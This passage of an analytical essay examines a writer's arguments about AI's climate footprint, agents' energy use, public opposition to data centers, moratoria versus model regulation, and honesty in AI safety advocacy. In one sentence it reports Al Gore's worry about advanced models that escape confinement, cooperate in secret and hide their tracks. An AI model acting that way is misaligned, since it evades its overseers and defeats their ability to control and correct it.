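Total demand is the more serious objection for the climate. Data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their consumption has grown four times as fast as overall demand since 2017, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group. The agency expects this use to double by 2030. International Business Times' *AI Has an Energy Problem* (2026) puts the share at around 3% by the end of the decade. Masley often uses a smaller number, 0.23%, the share of all the world's energy, including fuel for cars and furnaces. Both figures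 are legitimate, but the share of electricity is a better measure of the strain on power grids.

Forecasts of emissions vary more widely. Masley cites an IEA projection that emissions from data centers worldwide will peak in the 2030s at about 320 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 0.86% of today's global emissions. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, draws on research by Will Alpine and colleagues and warns that planned US data centers alone could add as much as 662 million tons a year, or 45% of the US electric power industry's emissions.

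The higher figure is a maximum, since companies may never build some of these centers or may run them below capacity. Gizmodo says permits for gas-powered projects likewise state the most a company may emit, but it expects data centers to come closer to their limits than other projects as demand grows.

Willison (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, reports that Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, checked the numbers after reading Masley's cheat sheet and stopped worrying about individual use. She still considers AI's overall energy demand a problem, comparable to other sectors that need to switch to clean electricity, such as cars or heating. Individual questions to chatbots are only a small part of that demand. Gilbert suggests they may be as little as 3% of all AI use.

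In *Oh I'm using more energy*, Doug Belshaw, who co-wrote a paper on AI for Friends of the Earth, calls Masley's cheat sheet "whataboutism" and objects that companies are adding AI to so many products that people can hardly avoid it. The second point is a good objection to treating AI's growth as a series of personal choices. The charge of whataboutism is weaker, because nobody can decide what to cut first without comparing sources of emissions. Belshaw also doubts that blaming users is the best strategy and wants governments to regulate the companies, which is compatible with Masley's advice to individuals.

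Masley claims to be certain about the effect of personal prompts but is "pretty unsure" about AI's total effect, and suspects that AI will help the climate on balance by making other activities more efficient. The IEA estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, several times what data centers would emit. The expected climate benefit is the least secure part of Masley's case. Beyond Fossil Fuels examined claims that AI will help the climate and found that most had weak evidence or none.

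### Agents

Belshaw also notes that newer models work through a chain of reasoning, which in effect runs several queries for each question. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, run many more. Masley's argument depends on a limit to how many replies a person can read in a day, and agents remove that limit because they can send requests all night without anyone reading the replies.

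Willison reports Arthur Clune's estimate that a developer who spends $100 a day on AI output could end the year with the emissions of a short-haul flight or a 600-mile drive. Masley equates one prompt with driving four feet, so 600 miles is about 790,000 prompts, or nearly 2,200 a day. The year's emissions from this use would be around 1.4% of an average American's total, which is noticeable but still small compared with regularly driving to work.

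Clune's estimate dates from May 2025, and someone who runs many agents at once could exceed it several times over. Clune also calculated that having AI watch all 10 million security cameras in the UK, at one frame per second, would take the output of a one-gigawatt nuclear plant. For automated uses like these, the energy per task and the number of tasks matter far more than the average energy use of a chatbot reply.

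### What Masley ranks above it

Masley considers economics, war, philosophy of mind and the risks of very advanced AI far more important than the water used by individual data centers, and expects public debate to shift toward them. Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner, took a similar position in September 2026. Gore said that all AI data centers together emit only a fraction of what the world's uncovered landfills do, and called the data centers' emissions a "cause for concern but not panic".

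According to Begeek's *L'essor des data centers pour l'IA relance le débat sur l'énergie* (2026), Gore worries more about jobs and about advanced models that escape confinement, cooperate in secret and hide their tracks. Gore also believes that AI executives who warn of such dangers are sincere. A Financial Times headline gave a different impression, saying that Gore "downplays AI threats", but the story was mainly about the climate. Gore co-founded an investment firm that holds shares in Microsoft and other companies with an interest in AI, which is a reason to treat Gore's reassurance with some caution.

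Joshi (2026), a climate writer who had earlier criticized Masley's posts, objected that landfills emit so much that fixing them would save more than many worthwhile climate measures, and that nobody proposes to drop all those measures. Joshi also argued that it is better to stop new gas plants now than to struggle with their emissions in 2035.

That is a point about tractability, which Masley's rules of comparison barely cover. A smaller source of emissions can deserve attention before a larger one if people can cheaply stop it from being built. Gore seems to partly agree. Begeek reports that he objects to new gas turbines for data centers because they commit the world to decades of fossil fuel use.

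Masley's arithmetic shows that cutting an ordinary person's chatbot use is a very poor way to reduce emissions. It gives weaker support to the view that data centers as a whole are a moderate climate problem, because that depends on forecasts and on what companies build. Neither result is evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. If someone accepted every figure but thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was practically zero, even 320 million tonnes of CO2 a year would be the bigger problem to them. Masley needs the separate argument about what advanced AI could do in order to rank AI risk higher.

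## Why Masley does not back the data center backlash for the sake of AI safety

Masley does not back the backlash against data centers, even though companies use them to train the AI models that worry him. Burke reports in *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* that more than 150 towns and counties passed temporary or permanent bans in July 2026 alone. That month New York's governor also ordered the first statewide temporary ban on very large new data centers. According to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, the purpose is to work out how to measure their demand for electricity and water.

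People often ask Masley why not go along with the misconceptions behind the data center backlash, since the backlash might slow AI down. In a post from about the end of August 2026, Masley replies that the backlash looks "neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety", but calls this speculative and says it could be drastically wrong. Masley is firmer that people who worry about AI should not repeat false statistics to win allies.

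### What opponents object to

Masley thinks the backlash is mostly about the data centers themselves. If it were opposition to dangerous AI, AI safety advocates could simply join it.

In repeated polls, Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, has told voters that data centers power the internet, apps and AI, and then asked, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In the 2025 poll, 44% supported one and 42% opposed it. By May 2026 support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%. TechRadar (2026) reports that 75% of 2,045 registered voters were opposed in mid-August.

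Those numbers show how quickly opinion moved but not why, so Masley relies on other pollsters for reasons. In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills.

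Masley estimates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. The range is wide because Gallup counted negative views of AI and specific worries about it separately and didn't publish the overlap. Masley concludes that at least three quarters of opponents didn't mention AI, which is slightly too strong, since his upper estimate would leave 73% who didn't.

People asked about building something nearby tend to answer about the neighborhood, and AI features more prominently in the answers to other surveys. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 67% pointed to rising energy bills and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations (Fortune, 2026). The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgment. Close to 80% of opponents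 had considered all five. People readily agree with items on a list, so this method probably overstates AI's importance as much as Gallup's understates it.

Very few of these people worry about losing control of AI. But resentment that corporations will take the gains is close to a concern about concentration of power, one of the four risks Masley lists.

Masley also considers whether people oppose data centers to get back at big tech. If so, they should also dislike the companies and their other buildings. But only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular large buildings in the country. This is good evidence that opponents aren't simply taking revenge. However, AI data centers poll worse than ordinary ones, which Masley admits could reflect dislike of AI or just the size of the new sites.

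Masley himself attributes the backlash to years of alarming news coverage. One widely repeated claim, that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%, came from a wholesale price at a single point on the grid. His explanation fits a Pew Research Center finding, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), that living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views. Masley also cited a survey in which support seemed to jump by 31 points once voters learned that a center would recycle its water, but he retracted that argument when a reader pointed out that the result meant something else.

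### The argument about trust

An earlier essay, *Data centers and low social trust* (Masley, 2025), attributes the backlash to deeper attitudes. It lists eight beliefs that Masley says are common among populists with very little trust, including that every trade has a loser, that every trade-off is a trick, that big institutions are always less trustworthy than small ones, and that information isn't worth spending physical resources on. Masley answers each belief, pointing out, for example, that a book is valuable almost entirely for its information. Because of AI, Masley has the most sympathy for the belief that technology is making the world worse.

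The essay says that a significant part of the strongest opposition comes from people who hold these beliefs, rather than from people whom data centers have harmed. This is hard to reconcile with the later post on polling, in which Masley says it is more respectful to take voters' stated reasons seriously than to guess at their psychology. The two are consistent only if the essay is about the loudest opponents and the polling post is about everyone else.

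Karpf (2026) thinks the distrust is sensible because companies can revise every assurance they give about a data center. That is a good reason to want promises in writing, but it doesn't show that every trade has a loser. AI safety advocates should find that reason familiar. Masley trusts tech companies more than he trusts many local small businesses, except on the risks of advanced AI, where the public would have to doubt what companies say about their own models.

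### What a ban would do to AI progress

Masley expects most bans to move data centers rather than stop them, because land is plentiful and counties compete for projects that others reject. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, estimates that even if no data centers moved, a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by only about 5 to 10 hours.

Masley repeats this figure without the calculation behind it, but we can roughly check it. An average state would host a fiftieth of the country's new data centers. If AI slowed down in proportion to the lost construction, a year's ban in that state would delay AI by a fiftieth of a year, or about 175 hours. The effect would have to be 18 to 35 times smaller to get 5 to 10 hours. That is possible, because companies also have existing data centers and sites abroad, and much progress comes from better methods. The figure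 would be too low for a state like Virginia, which has far more than a fiftieth of the industry.

The estimate also raises a problem for Masley's one exception, a national moratorium with strict export controls to stop China from catching up, which he says might be good policy. Fifty delays of 5 to 10 hours add up to only 10 to 21 days. Narayanan already assumes that no blocked project gets built elsewhere, so preventing relocation can't explain why a national ban would do so much more. The ban would have to last for years, or do disproportionate damage once companies had no spare capacity left.

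There is some evidence that projects move. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a federal ban by citing a project that developers moved across the state line after it met resistance in Memphis. Developers now have fewer places to go, however. In August 2026 Texas froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state completes an audit (Truth on the Market, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026). Masley regards power as the industry's main bottleneck, so a freeze on connections in a large state matters more than another county's zoning vote.

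Any slowdown in construction will be hard to credit to protesters alone. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) point out that AI stocks were already falling before the November midterms because investors doubted that revenue would cover the spending. The research firm Gartner expected $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030 and only $3.6 trillion of related revenue.

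Masley also objects that bans restrict the wrong computers. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no ban that has blocked one. He argues that bans therefore mainly restrict inference, making AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while training continues, and that the public's understanding of what models can do falls further behind their actual abilities.

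This is right about the sites already running, but training and inference are not fully separate. Companies can move many chips between them, and a shortage for one may leave fewer for the other. Revenue from inference also pays for training, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. New York's moratorium covers data centers using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings, so it would apply to a future training campus.

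Masley also worries about where the backlash might push data centers. A few gigantic campuses are easy to find and could be easy to inspect, but training would be harder to monitor if companies were pressured to spread the computing across smaller buildings. Bans could also push data centers abroad, beyond the reach of US law. Masley isn't sure whether that would be bad, since keeping them all in one country might concentrate power.

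### Whether moratoria crowd out regulation

Masley fears that voters will see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the industry than one who wants strict rules for AI models. A politician who backs a moratorium would then get credit for "doing something about AI", and a bill on the models themselves would look unnecessary.

The midterms gave this worry some support. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, lost to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for an immediate moratorium, and New Hampshire's Kelly Ayotte adopted the same demand and won. Of 41 ballot measures on data centers, 40 went against the industry. Krueger (2026) reports these results in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* but reads them as a demand for a pause on AI itself.

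Moratoria have not stopped legislators from proposing to regulate models. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. The news outlet Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is weaker and sets no binding federal safety standards.

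Senator Bernie Sanders is a clearer counterexample. In early 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national data center moratorium. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders evidently remained interested in the models after backing the moratorium.

Still, bills are easy to propose, and none of these has become law. Masley worries about what voters reward and what Congress then chooses to pass, and the votes of 2027 will be a better test of that. Some supporters of public control over AI share his worry. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut", and Brookings argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data and make the industry more transparent.

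Masley also blames environmental myths for the belief that AI is useless. People who think a prompt wastes a shocking amount of energy struggle to believe that it does something far more powerful than a web search. Masley kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because it was "so bad for the environment", and so never saw how quickly the models were improving. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly Masley's own encounters. Krueger cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favor pausing AI development, which they would have less reason to want if they thought AI was useless.

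### The case for joining in

Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal and founded a nonprofit that warns about its risks, agrees with Masley that a moratorium on data centers isn't enough. Krueger wants an international pause in which factories stop making chips that can train AI and switch to chips that can only run approved models. In a paper, Krueger and 26 other researchers estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Krueger sees the backlash as the start of a political majority that could demand such a pause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise calls for the movement to reach beyond its technical circle.

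The best argument for such a coalition is that its members don't need to share a reason for opposing data centers. A town can vote on a data center, but nobody gets to vote on a training run. Politicians who defy AI companies over data centers and win may go on to defy them over models. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that a moratorium is the public's only leverage for forcing democratic control of AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has already moved from data centers to models, calling for a pause on advanced AI to top the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

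However, opponents' reasons matter once the other side begins to bargain. Nvidia, Amazon and Google have announced ways to cut water use, and Pennsylvania's governor has offered faster permits to developers who meet the state's terms. Someone who objects to water use and power bills could accept such a deal and drop their opposition, but someone who objects to the training of dangerous models could not. If Masley is right about what opponents want, the coalition could dissolve just when AI safety advocates need it.

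Masley doesn't estimate how likely local bans are to lead to a national one. Even a small increase in that chance could outweigh the hours of delay from a single state's ban. Masley also wrote the post before the midterms made a national moratorium look more likely.

### Honesty as a strategy and as a duty

These points don't settle whether to repeat a false claim about water if doing so would help AI safety. Masley begins his answer with a thought experiment set in the 1930s. Physicists have just discovered the neutron, and you infer that nuclear weapons could appear within a few decades. You could try to make everyone accept your exact account of the danger, using emotional tricks on people the argument alone wouldn't persuade. But other people have their own theories and equally good excuses for using tricks. The debate would split into hostile camps, and by the time the weapon arrived,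 people would be too invested in their side to adjust.

Masley adds that it was good that academics and officials argued about nuclear weapons and disagreed wildly. But careful people also wanted some secrecy. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues to stop publishing work on chain reactions because he feared a German bomb, and the US government built its own bomb in secret. This doesn't refute Masley, because withholding a dangerous result is different from spreading a false one.

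Masley thinks AI safety advocates have a special reason to be careful, because every belief about the future of AI is extreme and people often use extreme beliefs as an excuse to break ordinary rules. A listener can't check whether AI will threaten civilization in 30 years but can check how much water a prompt uses. If advocates are caught lying about the water, the listener has good reason to ignore their other claims. Masley also expects bad statistics to attract people who won't question them, which would harm a movement that depends on judgment under uncertainty.

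Those arguments depend on consequences, so they would fail if lying turned out to work better. One commenter on the post doubted that honesty helps at all in public debate, since people make things up about effective altruists anyway. The same commenter, though, had become more favorable to EA because of its record.

Masley also argues that advocates should treat the public as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question. Winning such a friend over with a figure you know is false means tricking them into a position they might otherwise have rejected. He thinks this would be wrong even if it led to an excellent treaty.

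Someone who accepts both arguments shouldn't lie, but can still support a moratorium. Krueger's article, for example, argues for a pause without making any claim about water. The arguments also don't oblige anyone to spend years correcting other people's mistakes about data centers, so Masley needs the claims about effects to justify that work. He knows of no AI safety group that uses the false statistics, so the honesty argument mainly distinguishes AI safety from the wider hostility to AI.

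### The dispute over motives

Émile Torres, the critic who calls EA a dangerous cult, also accuses effective altruists of playing down the harm AI does now in favor of speculative harms. Masley doesn't answer Torres by name in the post, but comes closest to replying when agreeing that worries about jobs and economic power are "real and important" and complaining that many intellectuals treat any thought about the future as a distraction from the present. Masley also counts the air pollution complaints about an xAI data center in Memphis among the most serious real problems at any recent site.

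Torres's charge has force against the ranking of causes, because Masley puts AI risk first without giving a probability. It has less force against his posts on data centers, which argue that particular present harms are small, because a critic can check their figures without any view about the future.

Masley's funding also raises the suspicion that his opinion was bought. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and one commenter joked about Masley's "billionaire overlords". Masley doesn't mention the grant or its terms in his post on the backlash. But he was already making the same case about chatbots in January 2025, long before he wrote full-time, so the money probably didn't buy his opinion, though a funder can also choose a writer who already agrees with it.

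Masley volunteers the most personal doubt, that the beliefs in the post could all be "downstream of my desire to make the data center backlash fit conveniently" with worries about AI. There is some reason to take this seriously, because Masley had built an audience by correcting claims about data centers before working out whether that helped AI safety, and nearly every effect in the post then turned out to favor carrying on. On the other hand, before finding the error in *Empire of AI*, Masley had decided to pause the data center writing out of doubt about its value. Masley also says in advance that a national moratorium would prove the judgment badly wrong.
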